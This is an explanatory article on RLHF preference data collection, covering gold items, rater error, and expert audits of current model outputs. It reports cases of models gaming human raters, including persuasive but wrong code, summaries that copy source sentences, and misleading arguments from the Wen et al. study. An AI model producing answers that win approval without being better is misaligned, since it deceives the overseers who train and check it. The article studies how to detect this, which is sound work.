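# Expert audits of current model outputs and refreshed gold sets in preference data collection

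## How raters' comparisons train a model, and where checks enter

Developers train conversational language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers that a model has written and training makes the preferred kind more common. RLHF works only as well as the raters can tell better answers from worse ones. Developers therefore check the raters, usually by mixing in comparisons whose right answer is already known. These checks show whether raters are paying attention, but not whether they fall for something the model learned to do after the developer wrote the checks. Expert audits are meant to fill that gap. Reviewers with more knowledge, more time or better tools examine a sample of the model's current outputs, and developers use their verdicts to create new known-answer comparisons that replace the old ones.

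### From one choice to a changed model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how they trained these models with a team of about 40 contractors.

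Suppose a user asks for a Python function that merges overlapping bookings in a room calendar. The model in training, which engineers call the policy, turns a prompt into a probability distribution over answers. Sampling twice from that distribution gives two answers. Answer A is correct and has eight lines of code without comments. Answer B is longer, with a comment on every line and a demonstration at the end that merges bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 into one from 9 to 12. But when two bookings overlap, B wrongly keeps the end time of whichever started later. It therefore merges a booking from 9 to 17 and another from 10 to 11 into one from 9 to 11, which makes the room look free from 11 to 17.

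A rater is someone the developer pays to judge which of two or more answers is better, usually within minutes. In this example, the rater reads both programs, tests each with a pair of overlapping bookings, gets the right result both times, and picks B, which is better explained. Some projects collect more than a single choice. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and other projects record how strongly the rater prefers the winner. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce even these graded judgments to a record of which answer the rater preferred before using them for training.

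The reward model is a second model, which learns from many such choices to predict which answer raters would prefer. It gives every answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

B's predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give B an even chance, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The fit uses only those choices, so if raters pick answers with a demonstration like B's in seven comparisons out of ten, the fitted lead is about 0.85, whether or not the programs work.

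In the last step, the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence between the two models. To calculate the divergence, they take answers from the updated policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have given. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalty discourages reward hacking, which is raising the score without raising the quality,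 and preserves the model's command of language.

The penalty limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, but a bad habit can be close to that starting point. An exploit is a feature of an answer that wins raters' approval without making the answer better, as B's demonstration does. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's coding answers contain this exploit and that the reward model scores them 0.85 above the rest. The policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(0.85/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. The exploit's share rises from 1% to about 2% if β is 1, and to about 98% if β is 0.1. A heavy penalty would limit the exploit, but it would equally limit any real improvement that earned the same score.

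Developers can update the policy without using the reward model. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of human feedback that used direct preference optimisation, which updates the policy directly from the compared pairs. Meta still trained a reward model on its preference data and used rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers for the policy to learn from. A rater's mistake can therefore reach the policy directly from the compared pairs or through the reward model.

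Training changes the model's answers, so older comparisons go out of date. A checkpoint is a version of the policy saved during training, and an on-policy sample is an answer from the current checkpoint. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which contractors compare answers from the current best policy, the developer fits a new reward model, and training resumes. But most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Commercial vendors now deliver comparisons in instalments. In the typical contract that Lambert sketches, a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early material for poor quality.

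### How much human comparison is left

Developers have largely stopped disclosing how much they rely on raters, so the current extent is hard to tell. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The early projects collected between 50,000 and 200,000 compared pairs, and Meta gathered about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023. The share of model-generated training data then grew, and Meta described most of its training data for Llama 3 as model-generated. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not state how their developers used human-collected data, or whether they used any. This omission is equally consistent with having stopped using raters and with treating the data as a trade secret.

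Lambert, who has built RLHF teams, leans towards the second reading. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he reports that model-written text has largely replaced human writing for instruction data, the worked examples from which a model first learns to answer questions. He finds the picture mixed for preference data. Academic comparisons show model judges doing about as well as people, but the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models now do much of the scoring, while people still write the benchmarks and decide the right answers. Price explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a model's costs less than one cent. A $500,000 contract, which he considers small, would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 human comparisons at $1 to $10 each.

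Large collections of human preferences still take place. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one that sorted its annotators into groups of 500, each from a single country and language. Model judges are an imperfect substitute for human raters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared how people and models judge long answers with references. It found that the models' preferences differed substantially from people's and in some data followed superficial features such as answer length. Replacing raters with a model judge therefore changes which exploits work, but there is no reason to think it removes them.

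### Careless, fooled or badly instructed

A rater's label can be wrong for three reasons. The rater may have clicked through the queue without reading. The rater may have been careful but been fooled, as in the booking example. Or the instructions may have left it unclear what "better" meant, so that a careful rater who saw everything still chose in a way the developer did not intend.

Carelessness does the least damage per mistake. Suppose attentive raters would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, and one rater in five picks at random. The better answer then wins 82% of comparisons instead of 90%, and its fitted lead in reward shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.5. It still scores higher, and more labels will make the estimate more precise. If an exploit fools seven careful raters in ten, the wrong answer gets a lead of about 0.85, and more labels only reinforce the error. Lambert's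 rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias. That describes careless raters well but fails wherever most raters make the same mistake, and Lambert himself lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that sway them.

The developer guards against carelessness mainly with gold items, which are comparisons whose answers it settled in advance. It places them, unmarked, in a rater's queue. The gold items in use at a given time make up the gold set. For the booking task, a gold item might pair a working program with one that crashes on every input. Someone who guesses throughout has only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten such items right, so ten items will expose almost any guesser, but they would not catch the rater who preferred B, who would get all ten right.

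Gold items come from crowdsourcing, where employers rarely meet the people they pay. For the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), researchers randomly inserted two known recordings into each set of tasks to catch annotators who were inattentive or trying to cheat. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compares gold items with the attention checks used in surveys, and proposes choosing preference questions whose answers are highly certain. Preference projects use similar checks. In the collection behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a group could not leave its training phase until its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests, and the organisers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

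Highly certain questions are preferred for gold items because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, preference data often have no true label. In the InstructGPT project, screened and trained contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A developer who built gold items from comparisons on which raters disagreed would penalize people for reasonable opinions. Agreement between raters, the other common measure of quality, can also mislead, because raters will agree perfectly if B's demonstration fools every one of them.

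Unclear instructions call for a different check, because they cause the same misunderstanding across a whole batch of work. The check in *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark whose annotators judged videos, is typical. Inspectors looked at a random 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different annotator redid the batch. Sometimes the instructions themselves are at fault. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same choice could be correct under the first instruction and wrong under the second. The remedy is to write down which quality takes priority, since raters can't resolve the conflict by being more careful.

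Expert audits of current outputs are mainly meant to catch errors that careful raters miss because the outputs mislead them. There is good evidence that this happens and that training the model can make it more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with Python experience to judge whether single programs were correct. The students had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for right answers. They approved 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before reinforcement learning and 47.9% afterwards, although the model had hardly improved at the task. Inattention does not explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically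 failed the first test a student tried, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a student tried. These programs also had a tangled structure that made their logic harder to follow, so the students relied on tests that the programs would pass.

One reservation about the coding result is that the reward encouraged programs that work only on easy cases. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, imitating what they had seen evaluators do. A second experiment, in which the policy answered questions about long passages, avoids this problem because its reward model was trained on the votes of real users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Both experiments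 used models of seven billion parameters, which are small by present standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The mechanism does carry over, because it requires only a rater with limited time and a policy that is rewarded for the rater's approval.

Somebody has to know the right answer to find out that raters have been fooled. Here, an expert is a reviewer who has more knowledge, time or tools than the rater, and whose verdict serves as the reference. Wen and colleagues say the usual standard of correctness is the judgment of experts without a time limit, ideally several together, but that it costs too much to collect for all the training data. They also warn developers against relying on a quick look at a few examples, since whatever misleads a rater may mislead a developer too. In a spot audit, experts review a sample of the comparisons that raters have already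 judged. An expert with an unhurried hour for the booking programs would eventually try one booking inside another, see the afternoon disappear, and overturn the rater's choice. The pair, with A marked as the right answer, can then go into other raters' queues as a new gold item.

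## Why fixed known-answer items miss exploits learned in training

Expert time is expensive and the developer already has a gold set, so the case for new gold items depends on what the old ones fail to measure. The developer infers from a rater's high score on the gold items that the rater's other labels are good too. This inference works for carelessness, which shows up on every kind of item, but it fails for mistakes that raters make only when an answer has a particular feature, unless some of the gold items have that feature.

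Training changes how common such features are. In the booking example, 1% of the starting model's coding answers contained a persuasive demonstration. If the developer draws 100 gold pairs at random from that model, about two of them will contain exactly one answer with a demonstration. Suppose a rater always picks that answer, is always wrong to do so, and judges every other pair correctly. The rater will score about 98 out of 100. Later, when half of the policy's answers contain a demonstration, half of the live pairs will contain exactly one such answer, and the rater will misjudge all of those. The rater's gold score will still be about 98 because the gold items haven't changed, and it would be 100 if the starting model had never produced a demonstration.

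### The rules for a good gold item

A gold set has to stay fairly small because someone must decide the correct answer to each item, and each item takes a place in the queue that could have gone to a new comparison. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends a few tens of items, up to about a hundred, since a very small set leaves the check open to manipulation. Raters can also come to recognise items that a developer reuses. The answers have to be clear, so that a wrong choice reflects a rater's mistake rather than an ambiguous question. The items also have to look like the rest of the queue, so that raters take the same care over them as over everything else.

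The paper derives the last two rules from a principal-agent model, which is how economists usually describe an employer who pays for effort that it cannot observe. The company first announces a contract: a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater does well enough on n gold items. The rater then decides how hard to work. In the simplest case, each gold item yields a score that scatters around the rater's effort e with a variance of 1, and the company pays the bonus if the average score reaches a threshold τ. The chance of earning it is

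P(bonus) = Φ(√n (e − τ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The rater works harder until one more unit of effort costs as much as it adds to the expected bonus. Write W for the value of the bonus, c for the cost of that extra unit, φ for the normal density, and x for the rater's safety margin, √n (e − τ). The rater stops where

W √n φ(x) = c

As n grows, φ(x) has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so x grows only about as fast as √(log n). A rater who works exactly as hard as the company wanted still has a chance of roughly φ(x)/x, or of order 1/√(n log n), of missing the bonus through bad luck. The variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks at the same rate, and the researchers prove that no contract of this type can guarantee a faster rate while also inducing the effort the company wants.

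A conscientious rater's chance of missing the bonus falls slowly as gold items are added. If the bonus is worth five times the cost of a unit of effort, the chance is 2.7% with ten items and 0.7% with a hundred. If effort and the threshold had both stayed at their ten-item levels, a hundred items would have cut the chance to less than one in a billion. But a longer test is more precise, which lets the rater slacken without much risk, so the company has to raise the threshold close to the effort it wants. Paying in proportion to the average score would bring the company closer to its ideal outcome at the faster rate of 1/n, but with less control over how hard the rater chooses to work.

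The formula describes how much chance affects a pass-or-fail result, not the chance of catching bad raters, and effort is the only hidden quantity in the model. In the paper's version for comparisons, an attentive rater picks each answer as often as the ideal preference probability says, and an inattentive rater flips a coin. Effort is the share of comparisons on which the rater is attentive. In practice, the ideal probability comes from people's choices, so if most careful readers are fooled by a demonstration, a rater who is also fooled will appear fully attentive. A thousand gold items would measure that rater's effort very precisely but give no information about the demonstration.

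The paper uses a reward model to find items with clear answers. For each pair, the model estimates the probability p that people would prefer one answer. The certainty of the pair is 2|p − ½|, which ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 when the predicted preference is certain. The developer takes the most certain pairs as gold items, and experts can filter them by hand. In most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

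They then tested the gold items on 90 paid annotators recruited through Prolific. Each annotator judged nine pairs of answers to sensitive prompts and picked the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 annotators, the gold items were the two pairs that the procedure ranked as most certain. A second reward model, trained on the same dataset, gave the preferred answers in these pairs a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 annotators judged the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select, like an attention check in a survey.

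Among the annotators whose gold items carried no such line, those who got both right averaged 92.2% on the other seven questions, and those who missed at least one averaged 81.1%. With the added line, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%. Ordinary-looking gold items separated the better annotators from the worse by 11 points instead of 7. This only weakly supports the rule about appearance, because the two gaps amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question out of seven. The seven questions were also easy, because the researchers kept only pairs in which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%. The experiment shows that gold items can predict care on clear questions, but it did not test whether they predict how well annotators judge answers that mislead careful people.

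### What a certainty filter removes

Gold items selected for high certainty would probably not include exploits learned in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference probability of 99.99% requires a score lead of about 9.2. An exploit that fools seven in ten careful raters produces a lead of only 0.85 and a certainty of 0.4. A pair like A and B from the booking example would therefore rank far too low for the developer to consider it as a gold item.

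An exploit that fooled nearly everyone could get through the filter. The reward model would favour the wrong answer with great confidence, and the pair would enter the gold set with that answer marked as right. The rare rater who saw the mistake would then be penalised for it. Experts who filter the candidates might catch such an item if they spend longer on it than the raters did, but they will keep it if they only confirm that the answer looks obvious.

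A reward model can also be confident and right about pairs that raters get wrong, for instance if its training data included experts' verdicts on the same exploit. Such pairs would make excellent gold items. But someone would first have to discover the exploit, and a reward model trained on ordinary raters' choices has no independent way to detect it. Items that reach the 99.99% mark are therefore unlikely to contain an exploit that currently works on raters or on the reward model.

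The rule that gold items should have clear answers also conflicts with the rule that they should resemble live items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* calls for gold items that share both the format and the distribution of the live ones. Choosing the pairs with the most certain answers preserves the format but makes the gold set much easier than the live queue. This mismatch matters a great deal for catching exploits, though hardly at all for catching annotators who guess. It gets worse when the policy that generates the live items starts to change.

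### The summariser that learned to copy

An early RLHF project at OpenAI ran into this problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 on four tasks. Two involved style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs, and the main summarisation runs each used 60,000 of these choices.

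The researchers realised that a reward model fitted only to the starting model's outputs would have to score text unlike anything in its training data once the policy had changed. For the main summarisation runs, they therefore collected choices "online", meaning that raters judged the policy's recent outputs while training continued. They fitted the reward model once before training began and refitted it 19 times during training. Three-quarters of the choices gathered after the start came in the first half of the run.

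The gold items, however, all came from the starting model. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, had them judge many of that model's outputs, and kept those on which several raters agreed. It then mixed these items into the queues of freelance raters, tracked how well each person did, and removed those who did badly. At the start of training, gold and live items were indistinguishable because both came from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues report that the two became distinguishable as the policy changed. Scale sometimes also compared raters' choices with a few that the researchers had made themselves, but its routine check still used outputs from the starting model, while the live items came from the updated policy.

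By the end of training, the policy was copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, although nobody had built a copying mechanism into it. Raters preferred its summaries to the reference summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news articles.

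Copying is not purely an exploit, because it helps keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found that the copying policy made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The starting model did so in 6 of each. A model trained on the human-written summaries, which paraphrased more, did so in 8 and 19. Its errors often came from swapping names or running separate sentences together. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so a rater who rewarded copied sentences could have been following them sensibly.

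The researchers point out that this explanation does not account for why raters strongly preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones. They suspected that raters mainly checked whether a summary repeated the source, because that check is quick and let them get through the queue faster. The researchers had not noticed or penalised this habit, and they partly blamed online data collection, which made quality control harder.

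The gold items were unlikely to expose this shortcut. The starting model copied only some of the time, and its copied summaries were accurate while most of its others were not, so a rater who looked only for copied sentences would probably have picked the same summary as the trusted raters on many gold items. When nearly every live summary consisted of copied sentences, the shortcut no longer separated useful summaries from useless ones, but the rater's gold score would not have shown this.

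Agreement between raters was little help. After the project, two of the researchers judged 100 comparisons that five raters had each already judged. The figures below show how often two people chose the same one of four outputs.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
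| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

On the Reddit summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut that the researchers did not use. However, the margins of error nearly overlap, and on the continuations raters agreed more often with the researchers than with one another. The paper's main text also gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, while its appendix gives those figures for pairs of raters. The researchers were not a perfect standard either, since two of them disagreed on nearly four comparisons in ten. The most serious limitation is that all 100 comparisons came from the starting model, so nobody measured how well people judged the copied summaries that the policy wrote after training.

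Ziegler and colleagues recognized that it was circular to use Scale's raters to evaluate a model that Scale's raters had trained. They wrote that a good result shows that the model fits those raters' judgments but leaves open whether the judgments capture what the developer cares about. In this case, a developer who looked only at the 96% would have concluded that a model smaller than the full version of GPT-2 wrote better summaries than people do.

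The checks also caught problems late. Scale did considerable work to adapt its quality control to the fast pace of online collection, but label quality still slipped over long periods, and the researchers often discovered this only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. An earlier design, in which raters gave scores from 1 to 10, had also suffered from drift. Raters adjusted their scores as the policy's outputs changed, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same thing as a 7 at the start.

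A separate accident in the same project shows that gold items measure raters, not the policy. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy still wrote fluent text, but training now favored the outputs that raters liked least. Because the instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run ended. Perfect raters would have made no difference, since training was pushing the policy away from whatever they preferred. The researchers suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production, so that raters who see something wrong in the current outputs could stop the training.

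For future projects, Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect comparisons in batches. They would gather one batch from the starting model, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model held fixed, and then gather the next batch from the new policy. Each batch could take much longer than online collection allowed, which leaves time for checking, although how long a batch can safely last is a separate problem. Gold items will still go stale unless somebody makes new ones from each batch.

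### Careful raters and misleading answers

The copying case is ambiguous because a copied summary may be the better one. Wen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using tasks with known right answers. Their reading task used questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

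They screened their evaluators much as a developer would with gold items. They hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, gave each ten trial items, and dropped those who scored very low, agreed blindly with the model, or seemed to be cheating or careless. The 35 readers and 10 programmers who remained had shown some skill and diligence. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage while answering.

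After the policy was trained, these people's approval rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. On the reading task, approval of wrong answers also rose when a reward model built for that task replaced the Chatbot Arena one, by 24.1 points, from 41.0% to 65.1%. Depending on the reward model, 71% or 76% of the readers made more mistakes on the trained policy's arguments than on the original model's, as did 90% of the programmers on its programs, so a few gullible people could not have caused the increases. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases. The evaluators' explanations suggest that the original model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or absurd and its arguments sometimes drifted into supporting the other answer, while the trained policy's invented evidence sounded authoritative and its arguments stayed consistent.

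The design also shows how much a stale gold set would have underestimated the evaluators' error rate. The same evaluators judged outputs from the original model and the trained policy without knowing which was which. Gold items made from the original model's wrong programs would have put their rate of mistaken approval at about 30%, but the rate on the trained policy's programs was about 48%. Adding more gold items from the original model would only have made the 30% estimate more precise. Keeping only items with clear answers would have lowered the estimate further.

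Wen and colleagues traced the effect to the training reward. In another experiment on 160 of the questions, they rewarded the policy for being correct instead of for convincing a proxy of the human judge. Correctness improved, and mistaken approval rose far less than before. If flaws in the reward cause the problem, how large it is in practice depends on how closely a real reward model's flaws resemble those in the experiment.

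Other researchers later examined the published code and argued that the resemblance is poor. During training on the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but never the passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not check whether it was true. One of the reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena votes from real users, but those votes don't help it score claims about a story it never received. The policy did receive the passage, but the code cut it to the first 482 tokens. When the critics used the language model GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, it judged that about 88% no longer contained enough to settle the question. Without that information, the policy cannot learn to be right more often and can only learn to be more persuasive.

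The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy ended above 70%, whereas the original policy had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but returned to the truncated passages. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy. The harmful pattern must have disappeared at least partly because of the new model or the new prompts, but the critics did not separate their effects.

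This re-run covered only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. For the programming task, the critics noted that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might favour dense programs that people find hard to read. They did not repeat the training, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also did not run a study with people. They checked whether accuracy fell while reward rose, but a policy can pass that check while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. A policy that is right 70% of the time is still wrong 30% of the time, and nobody has measured how many of those wrong answers a reader with three minutes would approve.

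In their reply, the original researchers said that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. They used reward models without access to the passage to imitate a judge who has too little time to check a long passage for every answer. They said they had neither prompted the policy to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train without doing this. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

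The reply is more persuasive about intention than about realism. The study's evaluators had the passage for three minutes and could look up a quotation, so a reward model that never receives the passage is a worse judge than the hurried person it stands in for. The percentages from the reading task are therefore little guide to a training pipeline in which the reward model and the policy both receive the evidence. They are still a valid measurement of people. Once a policy had learned to produce persuasive wrong arguments, screened and motivated readers approved many more of them. The criticism weakens the programming result less, because the reward in that task imitated the simple tests that evaluators actually ran. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

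A fixed gold set is weak however this dispute ends, because a developer who has only the old items cannot tell whether training produces exploits rarely or often. The raters' scores would look the same in both cases, even though the old items will do little harm if exploits are rare and will miss most of them if they are common.

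## How an expert audit of current outputs works, step by step

To find out how common exploits have become, the developer needs experts to check the policy's current answers. Published projects document several steps of this audit, and the rest follow from ordinary reasoning about sampling and error. Suppose raters have judged 20,000 comparisons this week, all between answers from the current checkpoint. One compares the two booking programs, and the rater chose B, which loses the afternoon.

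### Drawing the sample and hiding the labels

The developer draws comparisons at random, giving each a known chance of selection above zero, which can differ between comparisons. Suppose 5,000 of a week's 20,000 comparisons involve code, and the developer draws 200 of those (4%) and 150 of the other 15,000 (1%). Each audited coding comparison then represents 25 comparisons, and each of the others represents 100. If the experts conclude that raters were wrong on 30 of the coding comparisons and 6 of the others, the estimated number of errors is 30 × 25 + 6 × 100 = 1,350, or 6.75% of the week's comparisons. Dividing 36 errors by 350 reviews would give 10.3%, which is too high because the sample has a larger share of code than the week did, and raters erred more often on code. If reviewers had instead picked comparisons that looked odd, the developer could not scale their count up to the whole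 week.

The sample has to include comparisons that nobody has a reason to doubt. Sending experts only the pairs on which raters split, or on which the reward model disagreed with the rater, would save expert time but would tend to miss successful exploits, because raters who are fooled the same way agree with each other. If a demonstration fools 95% of raters and three of them judge each pair, all three will choose the wrong answer 86% of the time, and a reward model trained on such choices will probably score the wrong answer higher too.

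Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took this shortcut in *Skywork-Reward-V2* when they assembled and cleaned 40 million compared pairs to train reward models. For most of the collection, they kept a pair without further review if their best reward model gave its existing label a probability above one half, and asked language models to reconsider the rest. This makes sense at this scale, but it lets through any mistake that the original label and the reward model share.

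The expert sees the booking request and the two programs in random order. The developer hides the rater's choice and the reward scores, because an expert who knew them might look for reasons to agree. The form should also allow "tie" and "unsure". *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar blind comparison of a trained policy and a base model on 100 science questions. The annotator saw a reference answer and the headings of a marking scheme, but not the models' names. The trained policy won 72 comparisons and the base model 6, while 13 were ties and 9 were unsure. Forced choices on those last 22 would have meant little, and in an audit some of them would have counted as rater errors.

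### From review to verdict

The rater tried programs A and B on one easy overlap. An expert with an hour can write a slow but simple program that marks every minute of the day as free or booked, then compare its output with that of A and B on a few thousand random calendars. A is right every time, but B fails when a short booking falls inside a longer one. For a factual answer, the expert would look up each claim in its source.

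Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested how much notes and tools help annotators check preference pairs. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model with an initial average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose to 71.4. When they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain, it rose to 72.1. The full protocol, which also required them to check factual claims with a search engine and run any code, raised it to 74.2. The smallest gain could be noise, since reward models trained on the three sets before the checks differed by up to 0.6 points. The full protocol's gain of 3.2 points is too large to be explained that way, but it measures the quality of the labels only indirectly, through the reward model.

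Their protocol let annotators consult language models but not leave the decision to them. Audits have another reason for this rule, since the demonstration that persuaded the rater may also mislead a language model. So running the code is safer than asking a model whether it looks right.

The expert then records which answer is better, how confident they are, and a reason that someone else could check. For the booking pair, the expert attaches a calendar on which B fails and notes that B's demonstration covers only the easy case. Writing "B has a bug" would be enough to correct the label, but not to connect this pair with other programs whose demonstrations make them look better than they are.

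Because the expert and the rater disagree, the pair goes to a second expert, who isn't told either verdict. Second experts should also review some pairs on which the first expert and the rater agreed. The audit might have arrived at 30 errors among the 200 coding pairs as follows. The first expert disagrees with the rater on 40 pairs, and the second expert agrees with the first on 26 of them. The second expert also reviews a random quarter of the 160 agreed pairs and finds one in which the rater and the first expert both missed a bug. One error in a quarter of the agreed pairs suggests about four in all of them, which brings the estimate to 30.

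Without the agreed pairs, the estimate would have been 26. Rechecking only the disagreements can remove errors from the first expert's count but cannot add errors that the first expert missed. The missed errors matter most, because an exploit that fools one expert is also likely to fool raters. Including agreed pairs also prevents the second expert from inferring that someone objected to a pair because it was sent for review. When two experts cannot settle a pair, the developer can ask a third or record it as unresolved, but should not use it as a gold item.

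### Sorting errors by cause

An overturned label is not yet evidence of an exploit, since the rater may have been careless, received unclear instructions, or had no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot from available cues, especially on questions of value. They examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. When the rater had no preference, an expert who overturns the label may only be replacing an arbitrary choice with a personal one.

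Three follow-up checks can help separate the causes without taking an expert's time. The developer can give the pair to the same rater again a few weeks later, give it to other attentive raters, or show the original rater the defect and ask them to choose again. The table shows the expected results when A is the better answer and the rater chose B.

| Cause | Same rater, later | Other attentive raters | Same rater, after seeing the defect |
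|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Either answer | Mostly A | A |
| Exploit | B again | Mostly B | A |
| Unclear instructions | B again | Split by reading of the instructions | Often still B |
| No real preference | Either answer | Split without a pattern | Either answer |

Nobody has measured how reliably these patterns separate the causes, and a single pair will often be ambiguous. The booking pair should be easier than most. The rater chooses B again, most other raters choose it too, and nearly all of them switch once they see the afternoon disappear. If they had stayed with B because they valued its comments more, the instructions would be the problem.

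Asking the same rater twice can also check quality on its own, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a cheaper alternative to expert review. The company repeats some pairs in a rater's queue and counts how often the two choices match. Someone who flips a coin will match half the time, while an attentive rater will usually match, even if other people would reasonably choose differently, so the method avoids the problem that preferences have no single right answer. But a rater who is fooled by B's demonstration both times will match perfectly, so repetition can't replace the expert.

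### What the developer gets from a round

A round gives the developer an estimate of the rater error rate, a list of exploits and a supply of new gold items. The estimate is for the whole pool of raters and is of very little use for judging any one of them. If 100 raters did the week's work, 350 reviews would cover only three or four labels from each. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, even an ideal examiner would need 100 to 500 checked labels per person to assess a rater's effort reliably on three of the four preference datasets they studied, because most of the comparisons were close calls. They consider this infeasible for someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, and add that a company able to pay for so many expert reviews could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

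The list of exploits comes from the experts' reasons. An entry for the booking pair would describe the feature in general terms, as a demonstration that shows only cases the program can handle. It would also give the failing input, the estimated prevalence and the share of raters who were fooled. Another program on the list might read spreadsheets and come with a sample file that happens to contain no empty cells. The two bugs are unrelated, but both answers win approval in the same way.

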